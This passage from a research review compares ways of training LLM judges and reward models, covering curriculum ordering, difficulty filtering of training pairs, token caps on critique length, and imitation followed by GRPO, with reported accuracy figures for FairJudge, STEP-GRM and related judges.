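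Work on reward models comes close to testing this. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) moves from clearly different pairs of answers to more ambiguous ones, but its reward model outputs a number rather than a critique. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead orders the kinds of training. Its judge first imitates critiques that follow explicit criteria, then learns to ignore features such as answer order and length, and last trains with GRPO to give consistent verdicts whether it scores answers singly or in pairs. On PandaLM the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels 76.8% of the time, and leaving out any one stage lowered agreement by 1.1 to 2.8 points. These comparisons test whether each stage is useful but not whether the order matters.

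*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge, STEP-GRM, on pairs chosen by difficulty but in no particular order. After imitation training, the judge wrote eight critiques of each remaining pair, and the researchers kept the pairs it got right two to six times. Dai and colleagues used the same filter for mathematics problems. For a judge, the filter removes easy pairs much better than pairs that are too hard, because a judge that guesses will usually be right two to six times out of eight.

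None of these studies measures whether easy pairs first, or short example critiques before long ones, changes how long a judge's critiques become.

### What each method fixes in advance

| Method | The developer fixes | The reward decides | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques | Starting length and style | Whether critiques then shrink or grow | Think-RM, RM-R1, MR. Judge, STEP-GRM |
| Constant cap | The longest critique that can earn reward | All lengths below the cap | MR. Judge (1,024), STEP-GRM (2,048), RM-R1 (8,192) |
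| Staged cap | Each limit and when to change it | All lengths below the current limit | None |
| Choice or order of pairs | Which pairs the judge learns from, and when | Length on every pair | STEP-GRM (choice), FairJudge (order of stages) |

Token caps and example critiques interact. If the examples are much longer than the cap, most critiques receive no reward at first, and if they are much shorter, the cap has little effect. Think-RM's cap was about three times the average length of its critiques on HelpSteer2 after imitation, so it affected only the longest ones.

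Example critiques set the form of a judge's reasoning only until reinforcement learning begins. After imitation training, STEP-GRM's starting judge picked the better answer in 72.8% of HelpSteer3's validation pairs, and its judgments on single criteria scored 58.6% against references built from human feedback. GRPO with a reward for the verdict alone raised accuracy on the pairs to 74.9% but lowered the score on single criteria to 54.3%. Adding rewards and guidance for the individual criteria raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%.
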